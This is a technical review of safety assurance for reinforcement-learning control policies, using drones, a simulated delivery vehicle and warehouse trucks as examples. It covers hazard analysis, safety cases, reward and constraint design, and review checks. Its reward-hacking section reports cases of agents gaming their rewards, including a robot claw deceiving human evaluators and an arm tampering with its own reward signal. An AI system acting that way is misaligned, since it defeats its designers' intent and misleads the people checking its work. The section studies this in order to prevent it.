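Ordinary STPA relies on a diagram of the control structure. For a truck with separate modules for route planning, obstacle avoidance and braking, analysts can draw the modules and examine the commands between them. A neural network that turns sensor readings directly into wheel speeds has no such modules. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission instead of the controller. They train one policy on the whole mission, then split the mission into subtasks and test the policy on each.

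They also replace much of the analysis with experiments. Analysts still list unsafe control actions for each subtask, but they find out how these arise by disturbing the simulation. They add sensor noise, delay the motors, block part of the field of view or increase the wind, and examine the runs that go wrong. They then use the results to limit where the policy may operate, or to change the reward and the training programme. After retraining, they repeat the process.

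The demonstration used a simulated delivery drone in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver its load within half a metre of the target. Senczyszyn and colleagues trained the policy for 20 million steps. They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance, in which the drone had to get past a tree to a target on the other side. They ran each condition 20 times.

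| Wind speed | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most failures to the drone's avoidance manoeuvres, which were too weak in the cluster of trees and sometimes too weak, sometimes too strong in the wind. This finding is more useful to a developer than an overall success rate because it identifies which manoeuvre needs more training and in which conditions.

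Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s, but their results do not support this. One of the 20 runs at that wind speed failed, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 14%. More seriously, the drone came within 0.25 metres of the tree even in calm air, where the success rate was 100%. They list this as a hazard themselves. Because a run can count as a success even when a hazard occurs, an operating limit should depend on how often hazards occur.

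In response, they added training stages with increasing wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not publish results for the retrained policy, so it is unknown whether the cycle improved the drone. They also acknowledge that the method depends on experts to choose the subtasks and is not guaranteed to find every way the system can fail.

### Why requirements have to cover whole missions

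After finding the hazards, engineers write requirements for the learned component. AMLAS-RL adapts AMLAS, an earlier York procedure for *supervised learning*, in which people supply the correct answer for every training example. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates AMLAS with a network that detects stop signs. One requirement is that the network detects a sign correctly in 95% of the video frames in which one stands within 80 metres. A tester can check this frame by frame, because a person can mark the sign in each one.

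Nobody can mark the correct wheel speeds for a driving policy in the same way, because a single command rarely shows whether the behaviour is safe. On the York vehicle's missions, a short time in an unsafe zone does little damage to the load, but about 20 time steps in total put it at substantial risk. Because the hazard accumulates over time steps, a requirement on single steps could not prevent it.

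Per-step error rates also make a policy look more reliable than it is over a whole mission. If a policy chose a wrong command in one step out of 1,000 and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong command in a 250-step mission would be about 22%. In practice, the errors are not independent, so an assessor could not convert a per-step rate into a per-mission rate without running the missions.

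Requirements for a policy therefore resemble requirements for the whole vehicle, and the resemblance is closer when the policy controls more. The requirement "do not collide" can apply directly to a policy that chooses both steering and speed, but if the policy only steers, engineers have to divide that requirement between the policy and whatever controls the speed.

### The delivery vehicle's requirements and plans

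The York vehicle has two driven wheels and must reach a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all in random positions. Three rings of 16 range sensors measure the distances to the goal, the zones and the obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step whatever it does. The vehicle's developers follow the six stages of AMLAS-RL, each of which adds evidence and a piece of argument to the safety case.

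| Stage | What the engineers produce | On the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | The safety requirements that apply to the policy | Three requirements |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that developers can use | No change, since the policy has full control |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, internal testing and verification | Random missions, plus starts near the obstacle for verification |
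| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results | Passed |
| 5. Model verification | Results from an independent team | Failed near the obstacle |
| 6. Model deployment | Tests in the complete system and a log of faulty behaviour | Not reached |

The three requirements are:

1. The vehicle reaches the goal with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
2. The vehicle spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
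3. The probability of colliding with the obstacle on a mission is at most 0.1.

The 20-step limit came from a HAZOP. The collision limit reflects the risk to the people who have to retrieve a damaged vehicle. These numbers demonstrate the procedure but would not suit a warehouse, where a truck that completed ten missions an hour could collide once an hour and still meet the third requirement.

The second requirement contains a slip. The HAZOP found substantial risk at "around 20 timesteps or more", but the requirement forbids only more than 20, so a hazardous mission with exactly 20 would comply. The requirement also does not specify whether the timesteps have to be consecutive, although the HAZOP finding concerned the total.

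Stage 3 differs most from the original AMLAS. In supervised learning, engineers collect data sets for training and testing, but a reinforcement-learning policy generates its own data as it acts, so engineers instead plan the situations it will meet. For the vehicle, the training plan placed all objects at random for each run and ended the run when the vehicle reached the goal, hit the obstacle or had taken 500 steps. The developers intended to check after the first 500 runs whether the policy had learned enough. Their internal test plan had 1,000 random missions, which could also end when the vehicle ran out of energy.

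A separate verification team wrote its own plan, which the developers could not see. The plan had 500 random missions and 250 that started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour, and used a program called PRISM to check the model against the requirements.

Keeping the verification plan secret prevents the developers from training for the test, deliberately or not. It also helps when they have trained several policies and submitted the one with the best internal results, because the best of several scores is usually partly luck, which does not carry over to new missions.

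### The results

In stage 4, the developers trained the policy with an algorithm that uses two neural networks, one to choose the wheel speeds and one to estimate the return. The internal results met all three limits, so the developers passed the policy to the verification team.

| Measure | Limit | Internal test | Random verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
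| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Near the obstacle, the vehicle reached the goal too rarely and spent too long in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to stage 3 to revise the plans for training, testing and verification, but their published example ends before a second round. An obvious change would be to start more training missions near the obstacle, because random placement seldom puts the vehicle there.

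The targeted missions revealed a weakness that the 1,000 internal missions had hidden. The requirements do not specify whether the vehicle must reach the goal 60% of the time from every kind of starting position or only on average over all missions. The verification team took the stricter view, which is safer because a warehouse may have a loading point right beside an obstacle, and every mission from there would be difficult.

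The York example does not state how many internal test missions ran out of energy, but the table implies that about 32% did. A mission could end only at the goal (60.2%), in a collision (7.56%) or with an empty battery. Successful missions had an average of 161 units left, so they took about 89 of a possible 250 steps. This suggests that many of the missions that ran out of energy had got stuck, and that a bigger battery would not have helped. In a real warehouse, staff would have to fetch the vehicle after nearly a third of missions, from aisles where other trucks were driving.

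### Does the evidence support the claims?

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the argument in a safety case as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. In the York example, the claim is that no mission exceeds 20 steps, but the evidence is an average over missions, so no valid rule connects them.

The 500 random verification missions averaged 15.51 steps in unsafe zones, but this doesn't show that every mission stayed within the 20-step limit. The average would have been the same if 369 missions, nearly three quarters of the total, had each spent 21 steps there and the others almost none. An average above 20, as in the missions near the obstacle, does prove that at least one mission broke the limit. The team needed to count the missions that exceeded it. Since no finite number of tests can prove that violations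 never happen, the requirement should also state how often a violation is tolerable.

The tests included too few missions to establish whether the vehicle met the required 60% success rate. It succeeded on 602 of the 1,000 internal missions, two more than it needed, but the margin of error for 1,000 random missions is about three percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 57% and 63%. If the true rate was 60.2%, the team would have needed about 230,000 missions to distinguish it from 60%. The failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, because the vehicle fell six successes short of the 150 it needed there and the margin of error was about six points.

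Model checking adds less evidence than its separate column suggests. The verification team estimated the model's probabilities from the 5,000 missions, and the model's state includes the remaining energy, which falls by one at every step. If the team kept the energy at full resolution, the model reproduces the proportions of those missions that ended at the goal or in a collision. The 60.4% is then a count over 5,000 further missions, with a margin of about 1.4 points, and still does not clearly exceed 60%. The model would have been more useful with a running count of steps in unsafe zones. PRISM could then have calculated the probability of more than 20 such steps, which cannot be read from the average.

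The evidence on collisions is the strongest. In the random verification missions, the collision rate was 5.4%, with a margin of about two points, well below the limit of 10%. Near the obstacle, the rate was about 7.6%, and its margin extends just past the limit. The internal figure of 7.56% needs an explanation, because 7.56% of 1,000 missions is 75.6 collisions, which is not a whole number. Either the number of missions was different or the figure measures something else.

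#### Following each requirement through the design

A reviewer can trace a requirement to the policy's inputs, the reward and the tests, though not to particular weights in the neural network. For the York vehicle, only the collision requirement can be traced to all three.

| Requirement | What the policy receives | What the reward counts | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal before the energy runs out | Distances to the goal, but not the remaining energy | Progress towards the goal | Success rate |
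| No more than 20 steps in unsafe zones | Distances to the zones, but not the steps already spent there | Every step in a zone equally | Average number of steps |
| Collision probability of at most 0.1 | Distances to the obstacle | Each collision | Collision rate |

The policy receives only the 48 range readings and has no memory of earlier ones. Given the same readings, it issues the same command after 19 steps in unsafe zones as after none, so the vehicle cannot drive more cautiously as it nears the limit. Adding the count of unsafe steps and the remaining energy to the policy's inputs would be a simple correction.

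The reward does not fill these gaps. The vehicle earns reward for reducing its distance to the goal. Apart from discounting, the rewards for progress add up to the same total whether the vehicle takes 90 steps or 240, although the second journey almost empties the battery. The penalty for each step in an unsafe zone is 0.1, whether it is the first step or the twenty-first. The penalty for a collision is 10, as much as for 100 steps in a zone. This may explain why the vehicle spent longer in the zones on missions that started near the obstacle, because escaping through a zone scored better than risking a collision.

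Those penalties assume the sign that the team evidently intended. The published formula gives the reward as

R = r − c

where r is the reward for progress and c is the cost. It then sets c to −0.1 in an unsafe zone and −10 for a collision. Subtracting a negative number adds to the reward, so the printed formula pays the vehicle 10 for hitting the obstacle. A policy trained on it would probably have collided far more often than in 5% to 8% of missions, so the error is most likely a misprint that never reached the code.

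The properties for model checking contain a similar error. The definitions assign state 2 to a collision and state 3 to reaching the goal, but the properties require a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. The vehicle would therefore have to crash on most missions. The published percentages make sense only if the labels are swapped, so this is probably another misprint.

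An assessor of a real safety case should not accept "probably" for either error, because both formulas are evidence. A wrong sign in the code would have trained the vehicle to do the opposite of what the third requirement says. A reviewer can catch such errors by working through one collision by hand, or by running the reward code on a recorded crash and checking that the score falls.

### Two other safety arguments

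#### Bragg and Habli's argument for a system that keeps learning

AMLAS-RL says most about what happens before a policy goes into service. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, concentrated on what happens afterwards. Their top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others:

- The system's current configuration is safe.
- When it learns something new, it changes its configuration safely.
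- If it cannot do so, it moves safely into a fail-safe state.
- The fail-safe state is itself safe.

They argued that the traditional approach, which predicts failures at the design stage and constrains the system to avoid them, would not be enough for a system that keeps learning in service. They preferred to add monitoring that detects when the system is drifting towards danger. For a truck, this monitoring could track the number of protective stops per hour.

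Freezing the weights removes the need to show that learning in service is safe. The other three claims remain, and AMLAS-RL mostly provides evidence for the first of them. It covers fail-safe behaviour in stage 6, where Imrie and colleagues suggest the team might add a mechanism that replaces a dangerous command with a known safe one. On an industrial truck, the conventional scanner and brakes would support the two fail-safe claims, whatever the policy's success rate.

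Bragg and Habli left the evidence for all four claims to later work, so a safety case built on their diagram has to supply it. They also identified a problem that AMLAS-RL does not solve. Strict limits on learning may prevent a policy from finding the safest behaviour, while loose limits let it make dangerous mistakes. They suggested letting it make those mistakes in simulation, but acknowledged the sim-to-real gap. The York example cannot test whether behaviour learned in simulation stays safe on a real vehicle, because its vehicle exists only in simulation. Imrie and colleagues plan a version with a real robot.

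#### A safety case for a model car

Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, wrote a safety case for the Quanser QCar, a physical, scaled-down research car with laser and camera sensors. Other researchers had trained its policy to cross a junction without traffic lights while up to three other cars approached, some driving cautiously and others aggressively. Sivakumar wanted to give researchers a complete safety case to study, because companies seldom release theirs.

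The hazard analysis followed the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 and produced two safety goals, which were to prevent collisions with other vehicles and to prevent unintended acceleration. Sivakumar derived three requirements for the policy from these goals. If the car detects another car in the collision area, it must slow down and must not cross first. It also must not try to cross first if its driving policy is of a lower level than the other cars' policies. Under a separate performance requirement, the car must avoid collisions at least 96% of the time.

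Some of these links are weak. None of the three requirements covers unintended acceleration on an empty road, because Sivakumar treats both goals as ways of preventing collisions. The third requirement depends on how other drivers behave, which the car does not know, according to the thesis. The policy therefore lacks the information it would need to comply, the same defect as in the York vehicle's 20-step limit.

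The test evidence is also thin, consisting of four junction scenarios that the cars completed without a collision. Even if these had been random samples, four successes out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 47%. Showing a rate of at least 96% at the same confidence would take at least 74 random runs without a collision. Sivakumar also uses these results to support three claims: that the requirements are valid, that the policy meets them, and that it still meets them after installation in the car. A flaw in the runs would weaken all three.

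Sivakumar applied only stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS because the policy already existed, which left out the independent verification in stage 5. A company that buys a trained policy might be tempted to do the same, since the supplier has finished the training and may not share the details. On the York vehicle, all three internal results were within their limits, and a team that skipped stage 5 would have installed the policy without ever testing it from a start near the obstacle.

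## Writing the reward and using it in the safety argument

The York vehicle's reward penalised one collision as heavily as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. None of the vehicle's three requirements contained that ratio, but training optimised the policy for it. Every reward sets similar ratios between time, damage and injury. They amount to a specification that nobody has written down or reviewed, although an assessor can work them out with simple arithmetic.

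### What a collision costs

Suppose a shortcut across a walkway saves a truck 40 steps, and the reward deducts 0.05 points for each step. The shortcut is then worth 2 points. If a collision costs 10 points and happens on the shortcut with probability p, taking the shortcut changes the expected return by

2 − 10p

This is positive whenever p is below 0.2, so training favours a policy that takes the shortcut even if the truck hits somebody on every sixth crossing. The break-even probability is the benefit divided by the penalty. For the truck to avoid the shortcut at a collision probability of one in a million, the penalty has to be 2 million points.

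Such numbers make training difficult. At that probability, the truck would incur the penalty about once in a million crossings. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CBF-RL* that training becomes slow and unstable when a policy seldom experiences the consequences of unsafe actions. When the penalty does occur, it obscures the 0.05-point differences from which the policy learns everything else. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Safe Value Functions* that an arbitrarily large penalty may cause poor exploration and numerical problems. A moderate penalty avoids these difficulties but allows many collisions.

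Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated how many collisions published rewards for self-driving cars tolerate. They compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the crash the higher score. They then calculated the *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked:

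G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the undiscounted total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimate a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 does.

The same test is easy to apply to a truck. If the reward is +100 for a delivery, −0.1 for each step and −1,000 for touching a person, and a delivery takes 600 steps, a successful trip scores 40 and a trip that hits somebody halfway scores −1,030. Despite the 1,000-point penalty, a truck that hits a person about once in 27 trips therefore scores as well on average as one that never leaves its parking space.

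Early in training, a harsher collision penalty can teach the policy to stand still, because a policy that drives badly scores best by not moving. Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the true reward strict but starting training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Discounting further reduces the weight of a penalty when the harm comes later than the benefit. Suppose the truck saves 2 points by cornering fast, and its load shifts and falls on somebody 100 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty of 10 counts for only 3.7 when the truck takes the corner, so the break-even probability of harm rises from 0.2 to about 0.55.

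Massiani and colleagues proved that in a system without randomness, some finite penalty always makes the best policy a safe one, and any larger penalty does too. The penalty that their proof requires contains the factor

1 / γᵀ

where T is the longest time that can pass between the moment a failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. For 100 steps, the factor is 2.7 if γ is 0.99, but about 38,000 if γ is 0.9. An engineer who shortens the policy's horizon to speed up training may therefore have to raise the penalty enormously.

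The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a flat collision penalty scores a near miss the same as safe driving. Some designers make the penalty grow with the speed of impact, or increase it as the time to collision shrinks. A penalty on time to collision gives the learner far more frequent feedback, but a truck that passes a few centimetres beside a standing person receives no penalty because it is not on a collision course. According to the same review, neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any fault, defines safety in a way that engineers could use in a reward.

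### Constrained training

Constrained training lets engineers set a limit on harm instead of a price for it. The training program looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of a run and d is the limit. The cost might be 1 for each step that the truck spends within half a metre of a person. Most programs handle the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is zero or positive. They train the policy to increase

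J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

and meanwhile raise λ when the average cost exceeds the limit and lower it when the cost is below. λ is still an exchange rate, but the program searches for its value, and the engineer states the limit in units that also make sense in a safety requirement.

A fixed penalty cannot do this job reliably. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a risky action earns one point and then causes a failure, and the designers allow the policy to take it one time in ten. The best policy always takes the risk if the penalty is below 10 points and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy scores the same.

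The constrained version gives the intended policy, which takes the risk at random, one time in ten. Engineers often remove such randomness from the finished policy so that it behaves predictably. That can change its expected cost, so they have to measure it again on the version they ship.

The multiplier method does not guarantee that a neural network meets even the average limit, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) note in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a correction, describes how standard updates can overshoot the limit and oscillate around it, so the result may depend on when training stops. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25 points per run. The three with the best returns had average costs of 47 to 52. Only one algorithm had an average cost within the limit, and it barely performed the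 task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best algorithm.

A policy can meet the limit on average cost and still far exceed it in individual runs. If 90 of 100 runs have zero cost and the other ten have a cost of 100 each, the average is 10. That is within a limit of 25, but one run in ten reaches four times the limit. In Tetteh and Fleming's test, the only algorithm that met the limit on average had a mean cost of 139 over the worst tenth of its runs.

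Engineers can make the average more useful by giving a run a cost of 1 if it includes a collision and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost is then the probability of a collision. The York vehicle's 20-step requirement could be treated the same way, with a cost of 1 for each mission that exceeds 20 unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 on the expected cost would then allow at most one mission in a hundred, on average, to break the requirement.

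This does not solve the problem of rare events, because the program raises λ only when it observes too much cost. If the limit is one collision in a million missions and the program estimates the rate from 1,000 missions at a time, its estimate is nearly always zero, and a single collision makes the estimate a thousand times the limit. Showing with 95% confidence that the finished policy meets such a limit would take about three million missions without a collision.

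An expected-cost limit also applies to a whole run, so a truck can offset reckless driving at one corner with caution everywhere else. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore replaces the single multiplier with a network that assigns one to each state, so that the penalty for harm can be high at a blind corner and low in an empty aisle.

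### Limits on the worst runs

Risk-sensitive training tries to control the bad runs directly, usually by measuring the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst runs. With 100 test runs, the CVaR at 10% is the average cost of the ten runs with the highest cost. In the example of 90 harmless runs and ten that cost 100 each, the CVaR is 100, although the mean is only 10.

Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter or tail-aware constraints on two navigation tasks with many hazards, in 38 training runs. On the task they studied most closely, all four failed in the same way. Penalising cost more heavily pushed the return towards zero but left the CVaR above about 130, or five times the budget. One family gave the policy its remaining cost budget as an input, which the York vehicle's policy lacked. These results suggest that adding it might not be enough.

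A method that penalised predicted tail cost kept the CVaR within the budget in every training run on three of four tasks involving simulated legged robots with a speed limit, but it succeeded on none of four navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming observed that tail control worked only where the policy could reliably produce runs that were both safe and successful. Such runs were rare or absent on the navigation tasks.

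A truck among people and racks has more in common with the navigation tasks, though these were small simulations and most policies trained for only a million steps. The number of hazards may matter more than the choice of objective. The CVaR was 41 with one hazard on the floor, 177 with eight, and 397 with sixteen, when the return also collapsed. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a builder could reasonably try clearing the truck's route before redesigning its reward.

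Even a policy that passes such a test is far less reliable than a safety function needs to be. If a truck makes ten deliveries an hour, the worst 10% of runs amounts to one delivery every hour, and the average over ten bad runs can be acceptable even if one of them was disastrous.

### Specifications in temporal logic

Some requirements concern the order of events, and a sum of points expresses these badly. *Temporal logic* describes what must happen over a sequence of steps. SpectRL, a specification language for reinforcement learning, builds formulas from four constructions:

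- "achieve b" means that the machine must reach a state in which b is true.
- "φ ensuring b" means that it must complete φ while b stays true throughout.
- "φ₁; φ₂" means that it must complete φ₁ and then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" means that completing either is enough.

For a truck, an engineer might write

achieve at_pallet ensuring off_walkway; achieve at_dock ensuring (off_walkway and forks_low)

A program turns the formula into a graph of smaller tasks, then derives a reward and trains a policy for each. Training aims to maximize the probability that a run satisfies the whole formula. Under this specification, a run that crosses the walkway fails however much time it saves. A reviewer can also compare the formula with the written safety requirements.

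A formula can be correct and still give the learner too little guidance. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that tightens such formulas automatically. It finds a task on which the policy succeeds too rarely, examines the policy's runs, and tries four kinds of change in a fixed order until one raises the success rate enough. The first kind can alter either the target or the permitted area, so it has two rows in the table. The success rates come from small simulated buildings that Ambadkar and colleagues designed to show each problem separately.

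| Change | Problem it addresses | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target area | Part of the target is a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Enlarge the forbidden area | The shortest route leads through a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint | The route is too long to learn in one piece | 20% | 90% |
| Shrink the starting area | The goal is out of reach from some starting points | 40% | 80% |
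| Add an alternative route | The direct route is blocked | 0% | Succeeds by the other route |

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the refined formula also satisfies the original one. The program therefore cannot weaken a requirement to make it easier to meet, which matters to an assessor. They also explain that no refinement procedure with this property can succeed in every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

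The practical results are modest. In randomly generated environments with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60%, but the target was 99%. Another learning algorithm produced no successful runs on some tasks, so AutoSpec had no examples to learn from and could not help.

An assessor should pay particular attention to changes in the starting area. The higher success rate applies only to the starting points that remain, so the safety case has to explain why the truck will never start from the others, or what happens if it does. The formula also depends on accurate labels. If the localisation system places the truck one metre from its true position, "off_walkway" can be true in the software while the truck is among pedestrians.

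### Reward hacking

In each of these methods, the engineers write down something close to what they want, and training exploits the difference. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. They compare the reward that the training program uses with the true reward, which measures what the designers actually want. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

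J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ is the expected return under one reward and J₂ the expected return under the other. Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the real outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning just the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the second result. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no result outscores one the owner would prefer, even though the reward ignores the kitchen.

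That reassuring case depends on the small number of possible policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may also choose their actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. A manufacturer therefore cannot argue that its simplified reward is unhackable in general, but it can check a finite set of policies. If it has ten frozen policies, it can rank them by training reward and by measured collisions and deliveries, and see whether the rankings conflict.

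The definition is deliberately strict, since a single pair of policies makes a reward hackable even if training would never find them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. This definition starts from a reference policy under which the training reward and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when optimising the training reward leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. For a truck, the existing rule-based controller would be a sensible reference, because the operator already knows how often it blocks an aisle or triggers a protective stop.

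#### Documented cases

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected machine behaviour, many of them from the original researchers. In one, a policy steering a boat in a racing game was rewarded for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players while catching fire, ramming other boats and never finishing the race. A truck that earned points for each pallet it lifted could similarly keep putting down and lifting the same pallet.

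Other policies exploited errors in human judgment. A robot claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object, and the human evaluators rewarded it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Simulators have loopholes as well. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, one team pushed ramps through the walls of the playing area. The other rode on top of boxes, because the physics engine let players push themselves along without touching the ground. When researchers removed the rule that ended a simulated humanoid's run after a fall, a search for varied gaits found one in which the robot slid on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the ground. On a real floor, these movements would fail or damage the machine.

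Some reward loopholes are hard to find by chance. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes an experiment with a simulated robot arm that could tamper with its own reward in a small region, as if holding down a button. Random movements were very unlikely to reveal this loophole, but a standard learning algorithm consistently discovered it once the arm's target happened to fall inside the region during training. A reviewer who tested the reward with a few random runs would probably have missed it.

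With longer training, an agent can also suddenly start exploiting a loophole in the reward. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward first rose with the training reward, then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. They also cite a study that built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging measures of actual task performance separately from the reward, which would reveal such a collapse. Dharna and colleagues advise developers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing.

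#### Hints about how to drive

Many loopholes come from *reward shaping*, in which designers add rewards or penalties to encourage behaviour they expect to help. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and found reward shaping in 13, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

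Shaping can be harmless if it leaves the best policy unchanged. The best-known method adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step, where s is the current state, s′ is the next one and Φ is any function of the state, such as minus the distance to the dock. Without discounting, these terms cancel out over any closed loop, so a truck that drives in circles gains nothing. If a designer instead pays for every metre towards the dock and charges nothing for driving away again, circling pays.

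### The reward as evidence

A high reward score is very weak evidence of safety. The truck loses 0.1 points for each step and 1,000 for touching a person, so hitting somebody once in 10,000 trips lowers its average score by 0.1 points. Arriving one step later on every trip, which is a tenth of a second at ten steps a second, lowers the average by the same amount. The reward still belongs in the safety case because it shows what the developers trained the truck to do and where they should look for problems.

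The safety case should record why each reward term exists, where its weight came from and what the developers changed. Published practice falls well short of this. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their rewards, and all eight teams that answered had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Of the ten papers they studied most closely, only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end a run.

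Those details can change the policy as much as a line of code can change a conventional program. Tambon and colleagues argue that the specification for learned software has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. A manufacturer should therefore keep the reward under version control and repeat the affected tests after every change, even if the new policy looks better.

The reward is also an input to the hazard analysis. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that it implicitly defines all of the policy's objectives, including safety. The team can go through the reward term by term and ask how a policy could raise its score by causing a listed hazard. It can also start from each hazard and check whether any term penalizes it. If none does, the policy loses no reward by causing the hazard, so either conventional equipment has to control it or the developers have to add a term.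 After training, the team can score the same runs on separate parts of the reward, which may show that a policy with a good total score does badly on clearance.

This review produces a list of incentives to test. For a truck, it might begin as follows.

| Feature of the reward | Behaviour it could encourage | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each step | Crossing a walkway to save time | Offer a shortcut and vary how many people use the walkway |
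| Penalty for a short time to collision | Passing very close beside people | Measure the sideways clearance |
| Points for each pallet lifted | Lifting the same pallet repeatedly | Count lifts per delivered pallet |
| A collision ends the run | Colliding when waiting would cost more | Block the aisle for several minutes |

As an example of the last row, suppose the reward subtracts 0.05 points for each step and 10 for a collision, with no discounting. Waiting for more than 200 steps then scores worse than hitting the obstacle and ending the run. At ten steps a second, a truck in a blocked aisle reaches that point after 20 seconds.

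These records support the claim that the developers looked for dangerous incentives and trained against them. The developers also need tests of the frozen policy to show that the truck rarely hits anyone, and evidence about the scanner and brakes to show that it stops for people.

### Can training lower the risk at source?

Some researchers would give the training objective more weight in the safety argument than this. If the policy learns to keep its distance, dangerous situations arise less often, so the protective equipment is triggered less often. This fits the established order of risk reduction, which starts with the machine itself.

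Yang and colleagues provide the best practical evidence for this view. They describe safety with a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. For a truck, h could be the distance to the nearest obstacle minus half a metre. A filter changes each command as little as possible so that

h(next step) ≥ ρ × h(now)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9 and the truck has a margin of 2 metres, it may use up at most 0.2 metres of that margin in the next step. During training, the robot carries out the corrected commands, and the reward penalises proposals that violate the safety condition. The policy thus learns to propose safe commands by itself.

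Yang and colleagues then removed the filter and ran the policy on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs when given sequences of commands that caused failures in policies trained without the method. The researchers argue that a filter used only at run time can make a robot overcautious, because the policy never learns what the filter will do.

A demonstration like this shows that the constraint shaped the robot's behaviour, but it does not provide a failure rate. Removing the filter also removes the mathematical guarantee. *HULK* (2026), which uses the same approach to train a humanoid for forceful whole-body work, acknowledges that the unfiltered policy and the approximate training filter "do not inherit the ideal invariance guarantee". A builder who wants the guarantee has to keep a filter running in service, for example as a shield that overrides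 unsafe commands.

Constraints in training are therefore worth having, and a manufacturer can claim credit for their measured effects. It could train one policy with the constraint and one without, run both through the same missions, and report the number of protective stops and the speed at blind corners. A clear reduction would support the claim that the machine places fewer demands on its safety equipment. It would not justify a lower performance level for that equipment, because the protective stop must still work when the policy fails.

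### Review checklist

Several of these checks adapt Knox and colleagues' list of eight sanity checks for rewards.

1. Obtain the complete reward, with every weight, the discount factor, the length of a step and the conditions that end a run. Confirm that it matches the code that trained the shipped policy.
2. Run the reward code on a recorded crash, a near miss, a parked truck and a good delivery, and check that the scores come out in the right order.
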